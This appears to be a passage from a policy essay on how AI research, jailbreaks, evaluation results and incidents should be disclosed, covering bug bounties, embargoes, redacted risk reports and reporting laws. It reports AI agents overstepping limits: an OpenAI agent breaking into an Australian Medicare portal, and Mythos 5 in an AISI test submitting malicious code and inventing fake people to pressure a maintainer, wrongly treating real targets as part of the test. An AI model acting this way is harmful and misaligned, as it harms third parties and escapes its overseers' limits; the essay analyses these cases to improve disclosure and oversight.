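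Shevlane and Dafoe start with how much a publication helps an attacker. It helps little if the attacker would have discovered the result anyway or got it from another attacker. The same is true if the attacker can't understand the result or lacks the money and equipment to apply it. So publication most helps people in what the two call a "Goldilocks zone", skilled enough to use a result but not to discover it.

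Different parts of a paper help different people. A new insight is most useful to skilled groups that had narrowly missed it. Code helps less skilled groups, and trained weights help anyone who could not have paid for the training. A laboratory worried about petty criminals could therefore publish the insight and withhold the weights. If it were worried about a rival state, it might need to withhold the insight but could publish the weights.

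Publishing a danger helps defenders only if they didn't already know about it and can do something about it. Software flaws are a favourable case because a programmer can often write a fix in weeks and send it to every user automatically. Shevlane and Dafoe contrast this with criminals who used AI to imitate a chief executive's voice over the telephone. The criminals exploited people's habit of trusting a familiar voice, which nobody can change quickly. Software that detects fake voices might help, but using it could mean monitoring everyone's calls, and attackers can train their systems to evade it.

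They conclude that publishing AI research will make misuse worse in a significant fraction of cases, and more often than publishing software flaws does. They reasoned from examples and did not count cases, so their conclusion is a good reason to doubt the software analogy but weak evidence about how often publication does harm. Mythos Preview also complicates the contrast because it found ordinary software flaws faster than people could fix them. Even for software, the benefit of publishing flaws depends on defenders having enough staff to fix them.

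Shevlane and Dafoe deliberately left out the benefits of openness unrelated to security, such as economic growth and faster science. They also note that open publication lets outsiders see what laboratories are doing and hold them to account. This seems the best argument for openness, because a company that keeps its findings private also decides how much the public knows about the risks it creates. Secrecy also tends to favour large institutions, since a list of trusted partners will include Microsoft long before it includes a volunteer who maintains a small but widely used program.

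Past alarms are another reason for scepticism. Interconnects' *Claude Mythos and misguided open-weight fearmongering* says many people expected disinformation to make open models unacceptable at some point between GPT-2 and GPT-4. That did not happen, because disinformation had other bottlenecks. But the article also says image generators are well past what is acceptable, since freely available models can make sexual deepfakes of people without their consent. Forecasters have been wrong in both directions, and a developer can reverse a decision to withhold a model but not a decision to publish one.

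### What a delay is worth

A simple model shows how much depends on the length of the silence. Suppose a laboratory withholds a result for T months, until someone else rediscovers it or it leaks. Each month of silence avoids an amount of harm h but loses an amount of benefit d. Restraint also has a fixed cost c, for things like security, reviewing the result and damage to the authors' careers. Then:

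net benefit = T(h − d) − c

As an invented example, let h be 10, d be 4 and c be 15, all in the same unit. Nobody has measured the real values for an AI result.

| Months until rediscovery or leak (T) | Net benefit |
|---|---|
| 2 | −3 |
| 4 | 9 |
| 7 | 27 |
| 10 | 45 |
| 12 | 57 |

Withholding a result breaks even when it stays secret for c / (h − d), which is 2.5 months here. If d is larger than h, as it would be for a result that defenders need more than attackers do, no delay is worthwhile.

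Sharing a result with selected defenders lowers d. If d fell from 4 to 2, a four-month silence would be worth 17 instead of 9, or 12 if vetting those defenders raised c to 20. Anthropic made roughly this bet with Mythos Preview. The formula probably undervalues this kind of restraint because it counts only harm avoided during the silence. If defenders use the time to fix their software, they also reduce the harm afterwards. With a capability finding, there may be nothing to fix, so silence would only delay the harm.

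### How fast others catch up

The full-size GPT-2 stayed out of public hands for about six months. DeepSeek's R1 came about four months after OpenAI previewed o1.

The best recent measurements cover hacking. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, compares open-weight models with earlier closed ones. The best open model of June 2026, GLM-5.2, matched a closed model from February on short tasks and one from the previous November on long simulated attacks. The gap was therefore four to seven months, shorter than the six to ten months for models released between January and September 2025. With the invented values above, silence would be worth between 21 and 45 with the older gap and between 9 and 27 with the newer one.

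These figures are only a rough guide to T. AISI measured how long developers took to match a model's performance, and a rival can do that with a different method, without rediscovering the withheld one. A skilled attacker might find a single result much sooner than anyone could build a matching model. AISI also warned that its results did not predict whether open models would repeat the jump that Mythos Preview had made.

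Closed rivals may be nearer. Epoch AI estimated that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend in cyber ability, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which appeared the same month, was about three months ahead. That suggests a lead of around four months over the closest competitor, though the wide interval means it could be much shorter. Mythos Preview may have had hardly any lead in finding flaws, as opposed to exploiting them. The start-up AISLE claims that some small open models could recognise several of the flaws Anthropic had showcased, although recognising a flaw is easier when someone has already pointed to the right code.

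Progress has also sped up. In November 2025 AISI estimated that the length of hacking tasks models could complete was doubling every eight months, and by February 2026 it had revised this to 4.7 months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends. A laboratory that based its plans on how long GPT-2 stayed secret would probably overestimate how much time it had. A leak can shorten that time further, and Stable Diffusion's 12 days would give a net benefit of about −13.

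Shevlane and Dafoe reject the idea that a laboratory should publish a finding whenever a rival is likely to publish the same thing soon. They think researchers should ignore that possibility and ask what decision they would want the whole field to make.

The arithmetic supports them to some extent, because T depends on what everyone else does. Suppose five other laboratories have the same result and each has a 10 percent chance of publishing it in any given month. The secret lasts about 2.4 months on average, and a sixth laboratory loses slightly by staying silent. If each of the five halves its chance of publishing, the secret lasts about 4.4 months, and silence is worth roughly 11.5. But no laboratory can make that change alone, and it may not even know who the other five are. OpenAI had this problem in 2019 when it tried to talk to the groups that had replicated GPT-2. It had to be candid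 about proprietary systems in these conversations, and it often didn't know whom to contact.

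## Should jailbreaks be disclosed in the way software flaws are?

Browser makers publish an address for reporting security flaws, so someone who finds one usually knows whom to contact, and both sides know roughly what will happen next. Jailbreaks seem suited to the same process, because a company can change the safeguards on a model it hosts. But a single jailbreak method can affect more companies than a typical software flaw does, and it can be harder to fix completely.

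### How coordinated disclosure works

The finder reports the flaw privately to the software's maintainers, with enough detail to reproduce it. The maintainers confirm the flaw, judge its severity and write a fix, while the finder stays silent. A deadline runs from the day of the report. Once it passes, the finder may publish even if there is no fix.

Anthropic follows this pattern when its models find flaws in open-source software. According to VulnCheck, a security firm that has tracked the programme, Anthropic gives maintainers 90 days to fix a flaw, can extend that by 14 days, and waits 45 days after a patch before publishing details. The 45-day wait gives users time to install the patch, which they need because attackers can find the flaw by comparing the new code with the old. Attacks on WordPress, a program that runs many websites, began 90 minutes after it received a security fix in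 July 2026, according to UT Austin RSOC's *Ninety minutes from patch to attack*.

Deadlines arose because private reporting alone often failed. In the 1990s many software companies ignored reports or threatened the people who sent them, so some researchers posted flaws on public mailing lists. That put pressure on the companies but also helped attackers. Deadlines were a compromise between private reporting and immediate publication. The CERT Coordination Center, a clearing house at Carnegie Mellon University, settled on 45 days in 2000, and Google's Project Zero team chose 90 days in 2014.

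A vendor can't suppress a report if the finder is free to publish it. But the vendor can pay the finder to give up that freedom, and a finder who fears a lawsuit may never use it.

Anthropic also keeps a public ledger of its findings. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) explains that the company first publishes only a hash of each finding and a date. It adds the status and severity after sending the report, and names the project when the disclosure window closes. Outsiders can therefore see how many reports are waiting without learning where the flaws are. A jailbreak researcher could publish a hash too, though it wouldn't prove that the company had received the report.

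### What happens to a jailbreak report

Many AI companies don't accept jailbreaks as security flaws. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (Piao, Li and Woods, 2025) studied the disclosure policies of 264 companies with substantial AI products. About 36 percent had no public way to report a flaw of any kind, and only 18 percent mentioned AI flaws. Eleven companies mentioned jailbreaks, and three of those accepted jailbreak reports as eligible.

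Google said it excluded jailbreaks because they affect only the user's own session and because fully preventing them "may be completely infeasible". It's true that a jailbreak doesn't steal another customer's data, but someone could use the model's answer in a cyberattack on a victim who may not be a customer. The difficulty of prevention is a fair reason not to expect a complete fix, but a report can still be useful without one.

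There may still be another way to report an excluded jailbreak. Five of the nine most welcoming companies had a separate channel for AI problems, and one bounty that Piao and colleagues quote is devoted to "universal jailbreaks", which work on many different harmful requests. Of the 33 bounty programmes they found with public information on rewards for AI flaws, 20 paid the same as for ordinary flaws, nine paid more than for most ordinary flaws of similar severity, and four paid less.

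Some bounties restrict what participants can say about their findings. In July 2025 OpenAI offered $25,000 for a universal jailbreak that got its ChatGPT agent to answer a set of dangerous biology questions, and participants had to sign a non-disclosure agreement covering what they found. It is sensible to keep the method secret here, but secrecy about the result is harder to justify, since a participant who defeated the safeguards could not warn anyone if the company did nothing. An agreement could keep the method secret permanently and still let participants announce, after a fixed date, whether they had succeeded.

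About two-thirds of the policies that mentioned AI included a safe harbour, a promise not to take legal action against researchers who follow the rules, compared with 18 percent of the others. Only 56 percent had guidelines on disclosure, so researchers working under the rest might not know when they could publish.

About 65 percent of the policies that mentioned AI gave a timeline for responding, compared with 31 percent of the others. But these timelines are promises, and there is little public evidence of how quickly companies actually respond to jailbreak reports. Piao and colleagues cite a case in which researchers told several companies about a weakness in their language software. The researchers received little response, and most of the companies had not fixed the weakness before the research was published.

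Longpre and Appel (2025), in *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*, report that many researchers never disclose the flaws they find, or tell only one of the companies affected. Terms of service that ban "reverse engineering" or automated data collection can deter them. The post summarises a proposal in which 34 authors from AI, law, security and policy ask companies to offer a safe harbour, pay bounties for safety problems as well as security flaws, and accept anonymous reports. Researchers would use a standard form that covers how to reproduce the flaw and how often the bad output appears, since a model can refuse a request four times and answer it the fifth. Longpre told Stanford HAI, a research institute, that the infrastructure for finding and fixing flaws at AI companies lags far behind that in cybersecurity.

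A safe harbour protects the researcher, but a report can also have serious consequences for the company. In June 2026 a warning from Amazon about a way to bypass Claude Fable 5's safeguards reached the White House. A source told Fortune (2026) that Anthropic had 90 minutes to withdraw the model. The Commerce Department then used export controls to bar Anthropic from giving foreign nationals access to Fable 5 or Mythos 5, but the company had no effective way to check its users' nationality. Anthropic restored Fable 5 on 1 July with extra safeguards.

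Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued that the bypass was narrow. According to a follow-up by Fortune (2026), the company also said that people could easily do the same with other available models, while officials said that the bypass unlocked dangerous hacking abilities. Both sides may have been right, since a narrow bypass can still be dangerous. But if other models had the same weakness, withdrawing one of them did little to stop attackers. The episode also gives companies a reason to discourage jailbreak reports, whereas a software vendor can usually expect weeks to fix a flaw before facing any consequences.

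### Telling several companies at once

Longpre and Appel point out that a flaw in one AI system often exists in similar ones. If the finder tells only one company and publishes once that company has fixed its model, attackers can try the method on other companies' models. The 2025 proposal therefore includes a Disclosure Coordination Center, which would send each report to every affected developer, hosting service and app maker. It would also set the delay before publication and handle requests for more time. Nobody could do this job in the bird-flu dispute. *FLARE-AI* (2026), a later paper on reporting AI flaws, describes efforts to catalogue them as still fragmented.

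The drawback is that every extra recipient can leak the information. This happened in October 2026 with a flaw in PHP, a programming language that many websites use. TechTarget's *PHP2Shell disclosure unravels after leaks forced early patch drop* (2026) traces the discovery to 11 August, when the security firm Calif found the flaw while working with an OpenAI programme. OpenAI and another firm, Wiz, found it independently in the following weeks. They and PHP's maintainers planned to release a fix on 22 October, but leaks forced an earlier release.

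On 20 October the official catalogue numbers for two flaws appeared on online forums, and people immediately started looking for the flaws. The maintainers brought the release forward by a day. Calif accidentally posted a video of a working attack, and copies spread before anyone could stop them. The software distributor Chainguard had received the fix early so that its users could update immediately. It then published the fix more than six hours before the official release. The PHP Foundation complained that attackers could study the fix while everyone else was still waiting for it. Chainguard's chief executive did not dispute the timing but objected to the complaint.

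The embargo lasted until almost the end, and the maintainers lost only one day to the leak. Even so, more than 30 British government services went offline while staff applied the fix. The catalogue numbers contained no technical detail, but people could infer from them that PHP had something worth finding, which is another example of Bostrom's attention hazard.

Attackers may not have needed the leak. *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* (Arghire, 2026) dates the first attempts to 17 October. Three teams had already found the flaw separately, so a fourth could have found it too. *PHP vulnerability post-mortem reveals bug was known two years ago* (Ferreira, 2026) reports that a small group of maintainers had known about the bug two years earlier. A disclosure deadline is meant to prevent such delays, but it can't help if nobody outside the project knows about the flaw.

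Accounts of the damage differ. Arghire describes mass activity soon after the fix came out, whereas SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* is more reassuring. One may be counting attempts and the other successful break-ins. Corvin (2026), in *PHP2Shell breach hits US government-linked network*, later reported 24 compromised firewalls and attacks on targets in four countries. By December, Irei (2026), in *PHP2Shell postmortem*, was asking whether the security industry had overreacted. The answer depends partly on how many attacks the hurried fixes prevented, which nobody can count.

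A rumour that someone had jailbroken a popular model would probably do less harm, because attackers already assume it's possible. But a dozen rival companies and thousands of app makers may need to know about a jailbreak. A coordination centre could limit the risk by sending the full method only to developers who can change the safeguards. It could send app makers a warning, with advice on what to block.

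### When finding outpaces fixing

A deadline is useful only if the people who get a report have time to deal with it. In October 2026, Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) stated that the company's models had found more than 29,000 possible flaws, of which people had checked about 6,000. By 2 November the total had reached 37,966. Anthropic (2026) had reported 5,087 of these flaws to 680 projects and knew of patches for 629 of them.

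Patrick Garrity, a researcher at VulnCheck, counted only 217 flaws marked as fixed in the ledger, with another 4,866 reported to maintainers and 193 not yet reported, according to *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026). The other entries are duplicates or withdrawn findings.

| | Anthropic's dashboard | VulnCheck's count |
|---|---|---|
| Reported to maintainers | 5,087 | 5,083 |
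| Fixed | 629 | 217 |
| Share of reports fixed | 12% | 4% |
| Fixes added since early September | 208 | 15 |

Both counts use Anthropic's data. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026), a comparison by a German news site, explains that the 629 includes every known patch, even if the maintainers never replied to the report, and that 217 of those are marked "fixed" in the ledger. The larger figure is therefore probably closer to the number of real repairs. KIberblick also notes that VulnCheck sells data on software flaws, which may explain the sharp tone of VulnCheck's review.

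By Anthropic's count, the backlog of flaws without a known fix is growing. A message on the security mailing list Openwall (2026) quotes the dashboard for 22 May, when Anthropic had reported 1,596 flaws and knew of 97 patches, which left 1,499 without a known fix. By November that number had risen to 4,458, although some of these may be false alarms, because Anthropic had sent 3,225 reports directly to maintainers without an independent check.

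Anthropic says that human checking is the bottleneck and that patches are slow to appear. In VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), Garrity argues that the company is shifting this checking onto the maintainers it promised to help. Of 34 reports the curl project had made public, its maintainers rejected 19, confirmed six as minor and had yet to assess nine. Both accounts can be true, because someone has to check the reports, and if Anthropic doesn't have enough people to do it, the maintainers have to.

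Waiting has drawbacks too. In *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, Garrity (2026) found that maintainers had already patched 18 flaws before Anthropic reported them. He also found that Claude had rated 91.5 percent of the findings as high or critical in severity, but maintainers gave those ratings to only 51.3 percent. If nearly every report is labeled urgent, maintainers can't tell which to read first.

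VulnCheck had already counted ten overdue findings in June. Publishing thousands of unfixed flaws on schedule would help attackers, but maintainers would stop taking the deadlines seriously if Anthropic kept extending them. The curl project has reduced its workload by dropping secrecy for less serious flaws. According to KIberblick, it has accepted reports of low- and medium-severity flaws only in public since 26 October.

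AI companies have paid staff, so they should handle reports of jailbreaks faster than volunteers handle reports of software flaws, unless automated tools start producing jailbreak reports in the thousands too. But it is harder to tell when a jailbreak has been fixed. A programmer can correct a faulty line of code and test that the flaw is gone. After a company blocks a jailbreak, close variations may still work, and stricter safeguards may also block legitimate requests, so an embargo that lasts until the fix is complete may never end.

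### Publishing before anyone depends on the design

Some findings need hardly any embargo because they concern systems that nobody uses yet. *AI helps uncover weakness in cryptographic method of Leiden researchers* (Leiden University, 2026) reports a weakness in HAWK, a digital signature scheme (a way of proving who wrote a message) designed to withstand attacks by quantum computers. In July 2026, HAWK was a candidate for an American standard, and nobody had deployed it.

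On 28 July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) presented an attack that its researchers found with Mythos Preview and that significantly weakened HAWK. HAWK's designers helped verify the result, The Hacker News (2026) reported, and withdrew HAWK the next day. The Hacker News found no independent reproduction at the time, but the withdrawal is good evidence that the attack was serious. Anthropic also published an attack on a deliberately weakened version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its kind. Neither attack affected any system in use.

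Entrust's *Claude Mythos Found a Flaw in HAWK* (2026) cites the episode as evidence that the standards process is "working exactly as intended". Entrust sells security products and wants its customers to trust the new standards, but the point is sound. If the attack had stayed secret, officials might have adopted HAWK, and fixing the flaw later would have meant replacing HAWK in working systems.

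The closest AI equivalent is a safeguard that researchers have proposed but no company uses. Anyone who defeats it should give its designers a short time to check the result, then publish the full method before any company relies on the safeguard. But a method that also works on models already in use needs the same care as any other jailbreak.

### Which jailbreaks suit a short embargo

Disclosure in the way software flaws are disclosed best suits specific methods that get serious help with cyberattacks or weapons from models that companies host themselves. A fix to a hosted model takes effect immediately, and attackers get no patch to study. A few weeks should usually be enough time for a fix before publication, compared with the 90 days Anthropic gives open-source maintainers. If a method works on several companies' models, all the companies should get the report on the same day and have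 the same deadline.

The embargo should end on a fixed date, because a company can always say that its fix needs more work. If the method still succeeds on that date, the finder can publish how often it works and how the company responded, but leave out the working inputs. The British editor who published the story about weak airfield fences similarly left out the locations.

Minor jailbreaks, such as those that only produce rude jokes, don't justify an embargo, and handling them privately would slow work on serious reports. Secrecy also does little good once attackers are openly sharing a method. App makers may then need the details more than attackers do, because they can use them to add their own filters.

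A short embargo is less useful for open-weight models, but it can still give companies that host them time to add filters and let developers of closed models check whether the same method works on theirs. Waiting longer than that won't make the copies people have already downloaded any safer. If the model offers attackers little help, the finder should then publish so that other researchers can test the next version.

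If an open model could seriously help someone make a biological weapon, whoever finds a jailbreak for it should probably withhold the working method indefinitely. Withholding it protects mainly against unskilled users, since skilled ones can often remove an open model's safeguards in other ways. But the finder should announce immediately that the safeguards fail, because the developer may be about to release the weights of a more capable model with the same safeguards.

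## Who should be told when a dangerous-capability evaluation finds something?

A developer can announce an evaluation result and keep the method private, as the finder of a jailbreak can. But an evaluation result also includes the conclusion, the score, the test questions and the model's answers. In a biology test, the answers might include instructions for making a virus, while the conclusion might be one sentence on whether the model needs extra safeguards.

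### What one system card disclosed

In September 2026 Anthropic published the system card for Claude Mythos 5.1, the version before its current restricted model. The company has two danger thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model crosses the lower one if it can significantly help people with basic scientific training make a known type of weapon, and the higher one if it can replace the world-leading specialists that a well-funded team would need to develop a new weapon. Anthropic was not fully confident about the lower threshold but treated Mythos 5.1 as having crossed it, and concluded that the model had not crossed the higher one.

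| Part of the result | What Anthropic published | Main reason to hold back more |
|---|---|---|
| Conclusion | Treated as past the lower threshold, judged to be below the higher one | It may draw attackers' attention |
| Scores | 0.81 and 0.87 on two long virology tasks, where anything above 0.80 is notable | Rivals learn where the developer stands |
| Test questions | General descriptions | Models could train on them |
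| Method | Time limits, computing budgets, number of attempts, experts' rating scales | Others could learn to draw out the same abilities |
| Model's outputs | Experts' ratings and a summary of common mistakes | They may contain help with a weapon |

Even a test of something harmless needs private questions, because a model could otherwise learn the answers in training. Anthropic ran one such private test with the biotechnology company Dyno Therapeutics. Dyno had already given the test to 57 people. The model is given RNA sequences, each with a score for an unnamed property, and designs new ones that should score highly. The sequences and the property are unpublished, so no model could have learned the answers in training.

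The published details let readers see weak points that they couldn't have seen from the conclusion alone. Two chemistry experts thought the model was about as helpful as a knowledgeable specialist, but a third gave it zero out of four. Another test measured whether the model could design DNA fragments that get past the checks gene-synthesis companies run on orders and then assemble into a virus. Mythos 5.1 met every criterion for one of ten pathogens. Anthropic doubts that these scores predict whether a design would work in a laboratory, and it plans to drop the test. None of these details would help anyone build a weapon, although an attacker might conclude from them that the model is worth trying.

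The verdict on the higher threshold is harder to check because it rests largely on reviewers' opinions that the model made overoptimistic plans, rarely had original ideas and sometimes misrepresented earlier research. To test those opinions, someone would have to read the attack scenarios that experts developed with the model. Anthropic shouldn't publish those scenarios, so outsiders need someone they trust to read them.

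Anthropic was more guarded about how much its models speed up AI research. It published its conclusion that AI had not produced a sustained doubling of the company's pace of progress, but the public version of its *Risk Report* (2026) leaves out many of the internal measurements behind that conclusion.

### When a developer redacts its own results

A developer that withholds a result may want to limit misuse, avoid embarrassment or protect a product launch. Outsiders can't tell which, and the developer may not be entirely sure of its own motives. A British editor who gets a request from the DSMA Committee's secretary can at least compare it with the unpublished story, but readers of a redacted risk report can't see what was removed.

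One remedy is to let an independent reviewer read the full version and tell the public whether the missing parts matter. METR, a non-profit that assesses AI risks, tried this when it studied the risk of AI agents operating out of control inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* states that, except where noted, the companies redacted nothing important to METR's conclusions.

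The result was very different when METR examined how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR could freely publish its broadest conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative in reaching them. Anthropic said it was removing "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers".

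That reason could be about safety or business, as with the company's unpublished capability research. The contrast between the two assessments suggests that companies find it easier to be open about misbehaving agents than about what speeds up their research, though two assessments are not much evidence.

METR negotiated the right to say whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether METR's findings depended on the redacted material. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers still can't check the conclusion, but they know how much of it they are taking on trust, which is much better than reading a report that doesn't disclose its omissions.

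An outside review is only useful if the reviewer can disagree. METR (2026) did disagree when it reviewed the section on automated research in Anthropic's February risk report, saying that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. It criticised a staff survey for its sample size and framing, among other things. However, METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* notes that the February report relied substantially on non-public evidence and that METR had not reviewed whether leaving it out was appropriate. For a different Anthropic report, on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, METR (2026) read the unredacted text and judged the redactions against four criteria. The depth of review varies between reports and depends on what the company agrees to.

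### The Medicare breach

Sometimes a developer finds a dangerous capability by accident. In June 2026, an internal OpenAI agent, running without the usual safeguards, was researching medical spending. It failed to get non-public data from one Australian health agency, then broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026) reports the government's statement that the agent reached both public and non-public files.

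Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what happened next from emails and text messages released to the Australian parliament. OpenAI's security team had documented the breach by 12 August, about eight weeks after it happened. On 10 September, the company emailed a public address for security tips at Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare. Nobody read the message for almost 36 hours. The agency confirmed the flaw on 15 September, and the prime minister's office heard about the breach nine days after the email arrived.

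These delays have different causes. For the first eight weeks, OpenAI apparently didn't know what its agent had done, which is a failure of monitoring. It found the breach only when it retrospectively reviewed "billions" of training and evaluation runs. It then knew for 29 days without telling the agency. The agency took several days to pass the news on, so even a prompt warning would have needed someone there to recognise its importance.

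OpenAI said it waited the 29 days because it wanted to finish investigating and then send a detailed account. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026), it conceded that it should have shared preliminary findings sooner. Wanting to send a complete account is a poor reason to wait when a server is open to attack. The agent had found a way to run instructions on the server without a password, and someone else could have found it too. Under coordinated disclosure, Services Australia would have been told first.

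OpenAI told the agency it had found no evidence that the agent had accessed patient records or credentials, and offered a briefing. That probably made the consequences less serious, but the agency could not check the claim until it knew about the incident. Kobie (2026) reported in *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’* that Anthony Albanese, the prime minister, complained about the delay.

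OpenAI has since become more open. By 16 October, according to Fortune, it had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, most of them from May or June. Other developers and possible victims can learn from the list, but they can't tell from it how many cases OpenAI missed or chose not to publish, and most of the published cases were already several months old.

### An incident in a government laboratory

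The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) had a similar problem in July while testing whether models could break into simulated networks, with internet access switched on and the developers' cyber safeguards switched off. AISI's *Incident Report* counts 19 actions against real people or organisations, in ten of 122 test runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. In the worst case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a public software project and created fake people to press the maintainer to accept it, but the maintainer refused.

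AISI's security team noticed unusual traffic on 28 July, three days after the behaviour began, and stopped the tests within about an hour. Before publishing its report on 4 August, AISI told GitHub, the website that hosted the project, and worked with it to warn the users the model had contacted. AISI also contacted other affected parties.

The report is unusually frank about AISI's mistakes. AISI had judged open internet access an acceptable risk for earlier models and did not reconsider quickly enough as models improved. Its monitoring was not designed to watch tests as they ran. Some of the instructions were wrong, which led the agent to believe it could not solve the task without exceeding its limits. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* adds that AISI searched about 40,000 old test transcripts for similar behaviour it might have missed.

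On 23 October AISI (2026) published a second investigation, into why the model had behaved as it did. Anthropic released its own analysis, *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), on the same day, so readers could compare the tester's account with the developer's. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) reran the scenario in simulation. The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were part of the test. It also frequently attacked in situations where, if asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. Other companies' models gave similar results, though the problem was most prominent in Mythos 5.

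AISI told the public a week after discovery, while OpenAI took about four weeks from documenting its breach to tell the victim. The comparison is a little unfair to OpenAI, which had to search an enormous number of old runs and hadn't set out to test hacking in this case. AISI also has no product to sell, and a story about dangerous models supports its case for existing. But AISI published its own errors when it could have left them out, which was useful to other testers because, as it noted, its settings were common practice in the field.

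According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the company reported three similar cases on 30 July, in which a misconfiguration allowed Claude models to gain unauthorised access to real systems during tests. Anthropic later signed an agreement with METR for an independent investigation, initially lasting eight weeks, and allowed its own staff to share confidential information with the investigators.

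### What the law requires

California's SB 53, in effect since January 2026, requires developers of the most advanced models to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. They must tell a suitable authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. If the 15-day rule had applied to the Medicare breach, OpenAI would have had to report it by 27 August, two weeks before it emailed Australia.

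The law probably didn't apply, because it defines reportable incidents narrowly. They include loss of control of a model that causes death or injury, harm from a catastrophic risk, and a model deceiving its developer in a way that makes catastrophe materially more likely. Breaking into a statistics portal doesn't obviously fit any of these. Even when an incident is reportable, the report goes to an office in California, and the law doesn't require the developer to tell the victim.

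SB 53 also requires large developers to publish summaries of their catastrophic-risk assessments when they release a new frontier model. They may redact these documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe and justify each redaction, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted version for five years. Somebody could later compare the stated reasons with that version, but the conflict of interest remains because companies may lawfully withhold trade secrets.

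The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is voluntary, but signing it is a recognised way to show compliance with the EU's AI Act. Signatories promise to send a first report to the EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities within two days of a serious disruption to critical infrastructure, five days of a serious cybersecurity breach, ten days of a death and 15 days of other serious harm. The five-day limit is closer to what Services Australia needed, but it is unclear whether the code covers an internal model that breaks into a server outside Europe.

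Under the code, the AI Office gets a developer's full risk report on a new model, unless national security law requires redactions. The public gets a summary only where it is needed to assess or reduce a risk, and the developer can remove details that would weaken its safeguards or reveal sensitive commercial information. This division is reasonable for the results of a biology test, as long as officials have time to read the full report and enough expertise to disagree with it.

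### Who needs which part

Affected third parties should be told first, and they need only a few details. Services Australia needed to know which server was open, how the agent got in and whom to call, but it didn't need OpenAI's full investigation or any information about how the agent worked. A developer should send this warning as soon as it has good reason to believe there is a problem, and should phone if an email might go unread.

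Government institutes are the best audience for methods and dangerous outputs. AISI can test models with their safeguards switched off and has specialists who can judge the answers. But a government may want a model's hacking abilities for itself. A bad result may also lead it to restrict a product, as the American government did with Claude Fable 5 in June. A company that expects this will be tempted to share less or test less thoroughly.

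Rival developers need warnings about problems that their own models may share. In March 2025, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, announced that all its members, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, had signed an information-sharing agreement. It covers flaws in models and safeguards, threats from misuse, and worrying capabilities, especially those relevant to cyberattacks and weapons. There is little public record of what the members have exchanged, so outsiders can't judge how well the agreement works. It also doesn't bind non-members, including the Chinese developers of the leading open models.

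A forum of competitors is a good place to warn that an agent creates fake identities to get code accepted, but a worse place to share a new technique that gets much better performance out of a model, because every member could use it to improve its products. Jailbreaks need a separate disclosure timetable because the recipients may be able to fix them.

The public needs the conclusion, the score and its known weaknesses, and a statement of what was left out and who has seen it. Most readers will never look at a virology benchmark, but the few who do can challenge a wrong conclusion only if they can see the evidence behind it.

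### Publishing how capable the models are

Until recently, leading developers rarely published the internal numbers they use to track progress. On 22 November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published the company's record of pretraining loss going back to GPT-3.5. On 4 December Jared Kaplan of Anthropic published his own company's record in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), calling the OpenAI article a valuable contribution and saying he was "responding in kind".

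Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. The loss measures how badly it predicts text it hasn't seen:

loss = −(1/N) × the sum of ln(p) over all N tokens

Here p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. Raising e to the power of the loss gives the perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely options the model is choosing between. The loss of OpenAI's models fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to about 0.76, a fall in perplexity from about 2.7 to 2.1. At the lower loss, the models began to solve open mathematical problems, according to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026).

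Pachocki wanted developers to agree on common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, and to cross each one only when they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. He admitted that the figures gave competitors "a clearer picture of where we stand" (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*), but thought shared safety measures mattered more.

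The figures might spur rivals by showing how far ahead OpenAI is, including with an unreleased internal model that competitors couldn't have learned about from its products. They also give any laboratory with enough money a target, because Pachocki expects "further transformative capabilities" at a loss of about 0.68 to 0.70. But he didn't publish how to reach it. Rivals already knew that better pretraining makes better models, and they could see what OpenAI's released models did. The figures therefore probably encourage them only a little more, and certainly less than publishing a new training method would.

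A limit is also impossible if nobody knows how close anyone is to it. OpenAI's disclosure drew a reply from a major rival within two weeks, which is more than most of Szilard's letters achieved in 1939. The reply also exposed problems with the proposed measure. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) sets out some of the figures, comparing loss with Anthropic's own index of overall capability:

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
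|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

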